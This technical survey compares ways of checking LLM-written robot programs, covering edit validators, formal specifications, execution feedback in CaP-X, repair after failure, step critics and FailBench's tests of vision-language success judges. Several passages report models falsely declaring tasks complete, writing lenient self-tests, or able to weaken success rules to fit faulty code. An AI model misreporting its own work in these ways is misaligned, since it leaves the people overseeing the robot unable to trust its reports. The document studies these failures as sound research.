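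A request such as "use velocity_2" is nearly unambiguous. The speed must change in every movement command, and everything else must stay the same. AKE writes its routines to a strict pattern, so Fares and Herbold could extract each part of the original and compare it with the edited version. Their validator also checks that names follow AKE's rules and that no commands are missing or added. For reversed routines, it checks the order of movements and whether the code follows AKE's special rules for leaving and returning to the robot's home position.

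They tested 1,720 routines and generated ten outputs for each request. These are the results with English prompts:

| Edit | At least one of ten outputs passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 99.4% | 74.1% |
| Add an offset movement | 92.0% | 39.9% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.7% | 52.9% |

Fares and Herbold report the first column as accuracy. It measures the model and the validator together, because without the validator a programmer would have to find the correct output among the ten.

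Even this validator seems to miss wrong distances. In a published example, the user asks for an offset of 200 on the y-axis and the output contains 100. The listed checks cover whether the program has a new movement, at the right position and with the right function, but not the distance. The 100 may be a misprint, but a validator limited to those checks would accept it.

Rules that can verify an edit this precisely could probably make it too. Fares and Herbold acknowledge this, but argue that a language model requires less specialist programming and handles unusual cases better. AKE's developers doubted that automating such simple edits would save much time with either method. Li and colleagues describe a later case study that gives some reason for caution, in which four engineers at a company that uses RAPID completed 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with a coding agent and 14 of 21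 without it.

### The methods compared

| Method | Source of knowledge | Errors caught | Errors missed | Human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse kinematics and collision checks | Model of the arm and its surroundings | Unreachable poses, collisions | Reachable but wrong targets | Describe the robot and scene |
| Simulated factory cell | ABB's controller software and a model of the cell | Reach errors, joint limits, failed releases | Errors outside the modelled physics or expected positions | Build the cell, confirm results |
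| Robo-Instruct | Rules for each primitive | Contradictions, such as a second object in a full gripper | Invented places, misread instructions | Write the rules once per robot |
| VeBot | Language rules, current map, robot state | Invalid commands, unreachable targets, likely collisions | Feasible actions nobody asked for | Build the language and its checks |
| PyTest suites | User's tests and goal coordinates | Collisions, lack of progress, missed goals | Conditions absent from the test world | Write tests for each kind of task |
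| RAPID validator | Original program and company rules | Unwanted or missing changes | Details without a rule, such as an offset's size | Write rules for each kind of edit |

### Who writes the specification?

All of these methods depend on people to write down facts or rules. *No Free Checker* (2026) points out that a rule-based check needs no person while the robot runs, because somebody wrote the criterion beforehand. Writing one is worth the effort for a joint limit, which stays the same for every task, but less so for instructions, because each new instruction needs a new criterion. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish workspace and speed limits, which are comparatively easy to specify and enforce, from the intent of a new instruction, which is hard to capture.

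One remedy is to have a language model translate the instruction into a formal specification, but the specification, like generated code, can be valid and still be wrong. Li and colleagues report results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. For about 70% of the descriptions, a planner could therefore find a plan that solves the wrong problem. A case study of the newer GPT-5 found that its formal models usually had correct syntax, but did not establish whether they were accurate.

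*VerifyLLM* (2025) contains a small example of such an error. For the instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve", it gives a formula in linear temporal logic, where $\mathbf{F}$ again means "at some point from now on":

$$\mathbf{F}(\text{heat water}) \land \mathbf{F}(\text{add tea}) \land \mathbf{F}(\text{serve})$$

The system checks the formula's syntax, which is correct. But a robot that serves first and heats the water last satisfies the formula. To require the steps in order, the operators have to be nested:

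$$\mathbf{F}(\text{heat water} \land \mathbf{F}(\text{add tea} \land \mathbf{F}(\text{serve})))$$

*LTLCodeGen* (2025) prevents syntax errors by having the model build the formula with ready-made Python functions, but the model could still use those functions to build the first tea formula. In *T3 Planner* (2025), people trained in formal methods check the syntax and meaning of what Gemini 2.5 Pro writes. This requires human effort that translation was meant to save.

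A correct translation can let a planner reject impossible commands. Li and colleagues describe Lang2LTL, which correctly translated 52 navigation commands for a four-legged robot, and the planner rejected the 12 that were impossible to satisfy. Code as Policies produced acceptable behaviour for 23 of the 52 and did not explicitly identify the impossible ones, although it handled rephrased commands better. Even a planner with a mathematical guarantee is correct only relative to its inputs, which *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) lists as the translated specification, the link between its words and real objects, and the model of the robot's actions.

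Some systems therefore check the translation or its consequences. In AutoTAMP, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, GPT-4 compared the planned path with the original instruction and revised the specification if the path did not match. Together with a syntax check, this raised success on a task with strict geometric constraints from 42.7% to 87.7%. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticize it.

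*SUN* (2026) describes a system that generates a rule for success independently of the program and freezes it before the model starts writing code. For "open the drawer", the rule requires the drawer to have moved a set distance. If the program reports success but the rule isn't met, the system records a "false completion" and returns the program for repair. Freezing the rule stops the model from weakening it to fit a faulty program, but doesn't help if the rule is based on a misreading of the instruction.

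*MetaAct* (2026) uses records of earlier runs instead of a formal specification. It replays each proposed restriction on those records to see how many failures the restriction covers and how many useful actions it would have blocked. This requires no new runs, but the records have to be sorted into successes and failures first, so the method still depends on a reliable judgement of what the robot did.

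## Feedback from watching the task being carried out

After the robot moves, researchers can use evidence that was unavailable to earlier checks, such as where the cube ended up. They give the model a record of what happened and have it write more code.

How much this feedback helps the model correct its code depends on how the result is recorded. Suppose the user asks for the cube to be moved to the right edge, where y is negative, and it ends up at y = 0.40. An error trace would be empty because nothing crashed. A printed position would expose the mistake only if the model now applied the rule that right is negative, which it failed to do when it wrote the code. A camera on the far side of the table would show left and right reversed, so the cube would appear on the right. The sentence "the cube is now at the left edge" would expose the mistake if its writer and the user meant the same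 side by "left".

### The eight settings of CaP-X

Fu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in CaP-X. Their seven core tasks are lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, re-stacking cubes, lifting an object with two arms, and handing an object from one arm to the other. They planned 100 trials per task in each setting. The 12 models included Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, and open models such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2.

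| Setting | Robot functions | Object positions | Attempts | Feedback between attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | convenient | exact, from the simulator | one | none |
| S2 | convenient | estimated from cameras | one | none |
| S3 | basic, with usage examples | estimated | one | none |
| S4 | basic, without examples | estimated | one | none |
| M1 | convenient | estimated | several | printed output and error traces |
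| M2 | convenient | estimated | several | the same, plus a camera image |
| M3 | convenient | estimated | several | as M1, plus a written description of the scene |
| M4 | basic, with usage examples | estimated | several | as M3 |

The scene never resets during a trial, so a model whose program knocks over a cube has to carry on from there.

Re-stacking shows why one attempt may not be enough. The program has to check how the cubes are stacked before it moves any of them. Given a short instruction and no view of the scene, the models left out that check and failed, so Fu and colleagues used this task only in the settings with several attempts.

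### Programs that run and tasks that succeed

Crashes explain only part of the drop in success with basic functions. The rest includes both semantic errors and correct programs that failed physically.

The human reference of 88.5% suggests how common such physical failures are. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote and debugged a program for each task. The simple cube tasks took them a few hours, while peg insertion and the two-arm handover took two to three weeks each. Their finished programs still failed in more than one trial in ten, and the stacking program succeeded in 73% of simulated trials. Few misunderstandings of the task can have survived weeks of debugging, so most of these failures probably came from inaccurate position estimates and slipping grasps.

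A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence about any single program. S1 supplies exact positions, which removes one source of doubt, but a cube can still slip out of the gripper.

### Printed output, images and descriptions

Printed output and error traces (M1) raised the success rate of most models. Fixing crashes accounts for only part of the gain, because a program can also print whatever its author wants to know. The more successful models printed the estimated positions of objects and compared their heights to confirm that one cube was on top of another.

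In one re-stacking trial, Gemini-3-Pro's first program ran without a reported error but didn't finish the task. The log showed a planned grasp for the red cube at (0.04, 0.09, −0.04), but the cube was at (0.69, 0.12, −0.09), about 65 cm away. The model inferred from these two lines that the grasp was wrong, and its next program rejected any grasp within 20 cm of the robot's base. That check catches the original fault but would still accept a bad grasp 30 cm from the base.

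Adding the current camera image (M2) gave worse results than text alone. Adding a written description instead (M3) gave the best results. A separate vision-language model first describes the scene in relation to the task. After each later attempt, it compares the new image with the previous one, lists what has changed, and assesses whether the task is complete. With these descriptions, Gemini-3-Pro did better using basic functions (M4) than it had in a single attempt with convenient ones (S2).

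Fu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble using images of a robot carrying out code while programming because they rarely see code and such images together during training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. M3 differs from M2 in more than the form of the information, since the describer also compares two images and judges whether the task is complete. The describer was always Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest vision model available to the researchers, so a weaker coding model received help from a stronger one. A fairer test would have each model describe the images itself before writing code.

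*CodeActionBench* (2026) similarly criticizes CaP-X for changing several things at once between settings, which makes individual effects hard to isolate. Going from S2 to S3, for instance, replaces the functions and adds usage examples. M1 and M2 are easier to compare because only the image changes.

Feedback also takes time. With Gemini-3-Pro, a stacking trial lasted 20 seconds on average in S2, 61 seconds in M1 and 114 seconds in M3.

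### The full agent

The full system, CaP-Agent0, uses basic functions and written descriptions, and adds a library of nine helper functions that Gemini-3-Pro distilled from successful programs by all 12 models. It also generates nine candidate programs per turn, three each from Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which a coding model merges into one. The merged programs tended to include fallbacks from the start, such as a simple grasp from above if the grasp planner finds nothing.

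The last column of the table comes from an experiment described below, in which the researchers asked the agent to verify its work more strictly.

| Task | CaP-Agent0 | With stricter verification |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97% | 94% |
| Stack two cubes | 98% | 100% |
| Wipe up a spill | 100% | 98% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% |
| Re-stack cubes | 89% | 88% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% | 66% |
| Hand over between arms | 20% | 12% |
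| Average | 68.3% | 65.4% |

The agent matches or beats the human-written programs on four tasks, but its average is 20 percentage points lower. It beats the human-written stacking program by a wide margin, probably because it can look at the result and try again, while the human-written program runs once. Trying again does not help with peg insertion. Fu and colleagues note that such tasks need continuous correction during the movement, and a program that receives feedback only after it has finished cannot make those corrections.

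The agent controlled a simulated mobile robot in two tasks, with 25 trials each. It picked up a radio in 56% of trials and a soda can in 72%, while the human-written programs succeeded in 36% and 72%. When the robot drove too close to the radio and lost sight of it, the agent moved the robot to a better viewpoint.

The system did much worse on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that rearranges familiar scenes and changes the instructions. Its average success rate was about 18%. When the program asked the segmentation model for the "alphabet soup can", it often got the tomato sauce. The robot can then put the sauce in the basket with every step running without an error, even though it has moved the wrong object. In crowded scenes the arm also knocked things over on its way to the right object, because the system ignored collisions when planning its paths.

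Newer models have largely overtaken that result. *CaPtain* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists 91.8% for the OpenRUA system with Claude Opus 5 on the same three groups of tasks, and reports that GPT-6 Astra with a coding system solves 94.0% of LIBERO-PRO episodes. These systems also have different tools, so the models don't account for all of the improvement. GPT-6 Astra did much worse with a harder robot, completing 22.5% of RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

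### Training on what happened in the simulator

Feedback can also change the model itself. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. The model writes several programs for a task, the simulator runs them and scores the outcomes, and training makes programs with above-average scores more likely. The researchers supplied exact object positions during training because a correct program might score badly if the camera gave the wrong position for a cube.

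| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The simulated results come from 100 trials each, with camera estimates instead of exact positions, and the real ones from 25.

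Before training, the model wrote a program that tried to stack a red cube without picking it up. After training, its program grasps the cube first and calculates the release height from the measured sizes of both cubes instead of adding a fixed 5 cm. The model learned to grasp first without a written rule that a robot must hold an object before placing it, because programs that skipped the grasp never earned the reward.

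As with the reward functions in LARG², a wrong score would teach the wrong behaviour just as efficiently.

### Resuming a task after a failure

A failure may become visible only long after the faulty step, when starting again would waste finished work and is sometimes impossible. RoboRepair, the system in *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains*, therefore keeps an execution trace of where the robot has been, what it has seen, what answers it has received and what it is holding. When something goes wrong, the language model receives the original request, the old program, the trace and the error, and writes a program that continues from there. For example, if a robot looking for a backpack finds the third conference room locked, the new program skips the two rooms the robot has already searched.

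The benchmark has 11 tasks with five wordings each, and the researchers generated 20 programs per wording. With GPT-4o, RoboRepair had a pass@1 of 57.2%. A version without instructions on handling errors inside a program scored 43.1%, and CodeBotler, an earlier system that cannot write a new program partway through a task, scored 16.3%.

That last comparison is lopsided. In eight of the 11 tasks, a person interrupts with new information, for example that John can only meet at three o'clock. A system that can't change its program fails these tasks by design, so it could pass at most three of the 11, or 27%. These eight tasks measure how well a model uses a correction after a person has noticed the problem.

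Some of the recovery programs went wrong in new ways. After one person turned down a plant, RoboRepair could write a program that asked everyone else whether they wanted theirs. In the coffee task it sent the robot to a room called "coffee machine", which didn't exist, and the recovery programs repeated the mistake. Another printed recovery program, for collecting expense reports, contains this test:

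```python
if prior_st["was_holding"] is "expense report":
    place("expense report")
```

In Python, `is` checks whether two values are the same object in memory, while `==` checks whether their text is the same. The `is` test can therefore be false even when the robot is holding a report, and the robot would then drive off with it. The next `pick` would fail because the gripper is full, which is the kind of late symptom RoboRepair was built for.

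The trace also includes any mistakes in the robot's own reports. If `pick` returns "Success" when the gripper has closed on nothing, the recovery program may skip that room too.

### A critic that watches every step

*MobiAgent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to judge the robot's progress while it works. The planner, GPT-5.4, chooses one step at a time, such as "pick up the can". A learned policy, rather than generated code, carries out the movement. A critic, also GPT-5.4, regularly compares recent camera frames with the current step and returns "complete", "incomplete" or "error". The critic is instructed to answer "incomplete" when in doubt.

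On four simulated household tasks with ten trials each, the system succeeded in 65% of trials with the critic and 10% without it. Much of that drop may come from the system being unable to tell when a step is over without the critic, rather than from uncaught mistakes. A version that kept the critic but could only repeat the current step instead of replanning reached 40%. The 25-point gap between this version and the full system is better evidence for the value of feedback. For example, if a can falls beside the bin, repeating "place the can in the bin" with an empty gripper doesn't help, because the robot has to fetch the can first.

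Liu and colleagues also ran CaP-X. On 16 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, it succeeded in 5% of trials, compared with 18.75% for MobiAgent after its first round of training and 27.5% at its best. In a second comparison, the robots only had to drive to an object and grasp it. CaP-X reached the radio every time but grasped it in only 2 of 10 trials, and it grasped the soda can in 8 of 10. MobiAgent grasped the radio in 9 of 10 trials and the can in all 10. MobiAgent's policies had learned from demonstrations in this benchmark, while CaP-X had no training for it. The mobile version of CaP-X also has no function for placing an object or pressing a button. The results reflect the quality of the movements more than the code or feedback.

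MobiAgent's own failures are often spatial. In one case, the critic accepted the robot's approach to a trash can although the robot was still slightly too far away. The robot then kept reaching for the can until it ran out of retries. On the real robot, the policy released a bottle just outside the rim of the bin and poured liquid beside a clear glass that was hard to see against a bright table.

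The critic can also judge one step correctly but miss a problem that will affect the next. After one successful grasp, the arm was raised and turned away from the bin. The critic correctly accepted the grasp, but the placement then failed because the arm couldn't move the can over the opening from that position.

### When the observer is wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 vision-language models could judge whether a robot had succeeded at its task, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a model recognises and the share of failures it recognises. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

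What that means for a robot's owner depends on how often the robot succeeds. If it succeeds in a share $p$ of attempts, the share of "success" verdicts that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If the robot succeeds half the time ($p = 0.5$) and the observer correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures ($s = f = 0.77$), 23% of its "success" verdicts are wrong. An observer that leans towards reporting success, with $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.64$, has the same balanced accuracy, but 29% of its "success" verdicts are wrong. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, these figures fall to 3% and 4% because there are fewer failures to miss.

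When the evidence was ambiguous, the strongest model whose reasoning the researchers could inspect tended to declare success, and longer reasoning didn't eliminate this bias. One source contains only failures, 30 in total. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 40% of them in the main test and 57% in a later run.

The models did best when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and worst when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. A cube at the wrong edge of the table is the easier kind of case. However, FailBench covers only failures of execution, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice that the program had the wrong goal. Cropping the images to the region that decides the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 percentage points, and a vote among the top three models helped even less. Models newer than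 those tested may well do better.

Training a verifier on robot failures does not guarantee reliable feedback either. In *Guardian* (2025), an ordinary vision-language model used as a verifier made a robot's performance worse because it often confused success with failure. After training on examples of robot failures, it raised the average success rate in real experiments from 45% to 54%, though it still accepted a grasp that had missed the plate. In FailBench, the trained model scored 0.85 on one of the data sources released by Guardian's developers, but 0.63 on average.

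Fu and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes misjudged whether it had finished, so they told it to trust nothing without explicit evidence and to treat missing evidence as failure. This didn't improve the average success rate, which went from 68.3% to 65.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A model can also write its own test, but the test can be wrong too. One of Gemini-3-Pro's programs counts a cube as lifted if it is higher than 0.15 m, because, according to a comment in the code, the table is "usually" at about 0. In the re-stacking log, however, the bottom cube is at −0.09 m. If the table is at the same height in both tasks, the cube has to rise 24 cm to count as lifted, and the program raises it by 25 cm, which leaves a margin of 1 cm.

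Evidence can also come from sources other than camera images. In CaPtain, every movement returns a short text with the reason it stopped, the distance covered, the peak force and the opening of the gripper before and after. If the gripper has closed completely, it isn't holding a cube, even if the image seems to show one. Fan and colleagues also trained their model, which has 4 billion parameters, to declare success more carefully. They gave 1 point for a completed task if the model declared it finished and 0.25 if it didn't, and deducted 0.3 for a false declaration. On 240 test episodes, false declarations fell from 7.1% to 2.1%, and the success rate rose from 55.4% to 73.8%.

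### The simulator's definition of success

All these training and test results depend on a success condition that somebody wrote into a simulator. The condition uses the simulator's exact positions, so it avoids the errors of an observer with a camera, but it can still measure something other than what a user cares about.

On lifting and stacking cubes, Fan and colleagues' model scored 75.0 under the CaP-X benchmark's standard time limit, just ahead of Gemini-3-Pro's 73.5. With more time, it completed 39 of 40 trials, so its failure rate depends heavily on how long it is allowed to run. Their reported success rate of 73.8% also falls to 67.5% if the model must signal that it has finished, which matters for a robot that would otherwise keep moving objects after completing the task.

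The timing of the check also matters, because a cube that the gripper is still holding on top of a stack may fall when the gripper lets go. In the version of Code as Policies that *TAMPAgent* (2026) uses for comparison, the model may mark a goal as complete only when new images show the result with the robot's hand withdrawn.

### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

Observing a mistake after it happens helps only if the task is still possible. A simulator can reset the scene, and a real robot can often recover, as when CaP-Agent0 found new grasps for cans it had knocked over, but no later program can put spilled liquid back in the bottle. This is a reason to keep the checks made before the robot moves, and to look more often when a step is hard to reverse. For example, CaPtain's movements normally stop at the first contact, so the model can decide what to do before the arm pushes any further.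 However, this also prevents the robot from wiping a table, which requires steady pressure.

Developers can also do most of the watching in advance. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent revises a program through trials on a real robot, requesting demonstrations when it needs them and using simulation selectively. The developers then freeze the program and test it 30 times on each of eight tasks. The frozen program still uses the cameras, but no person or coding agent takes part in the run, so the program has only the checks already in its code to handle situations that didn't come up during development.
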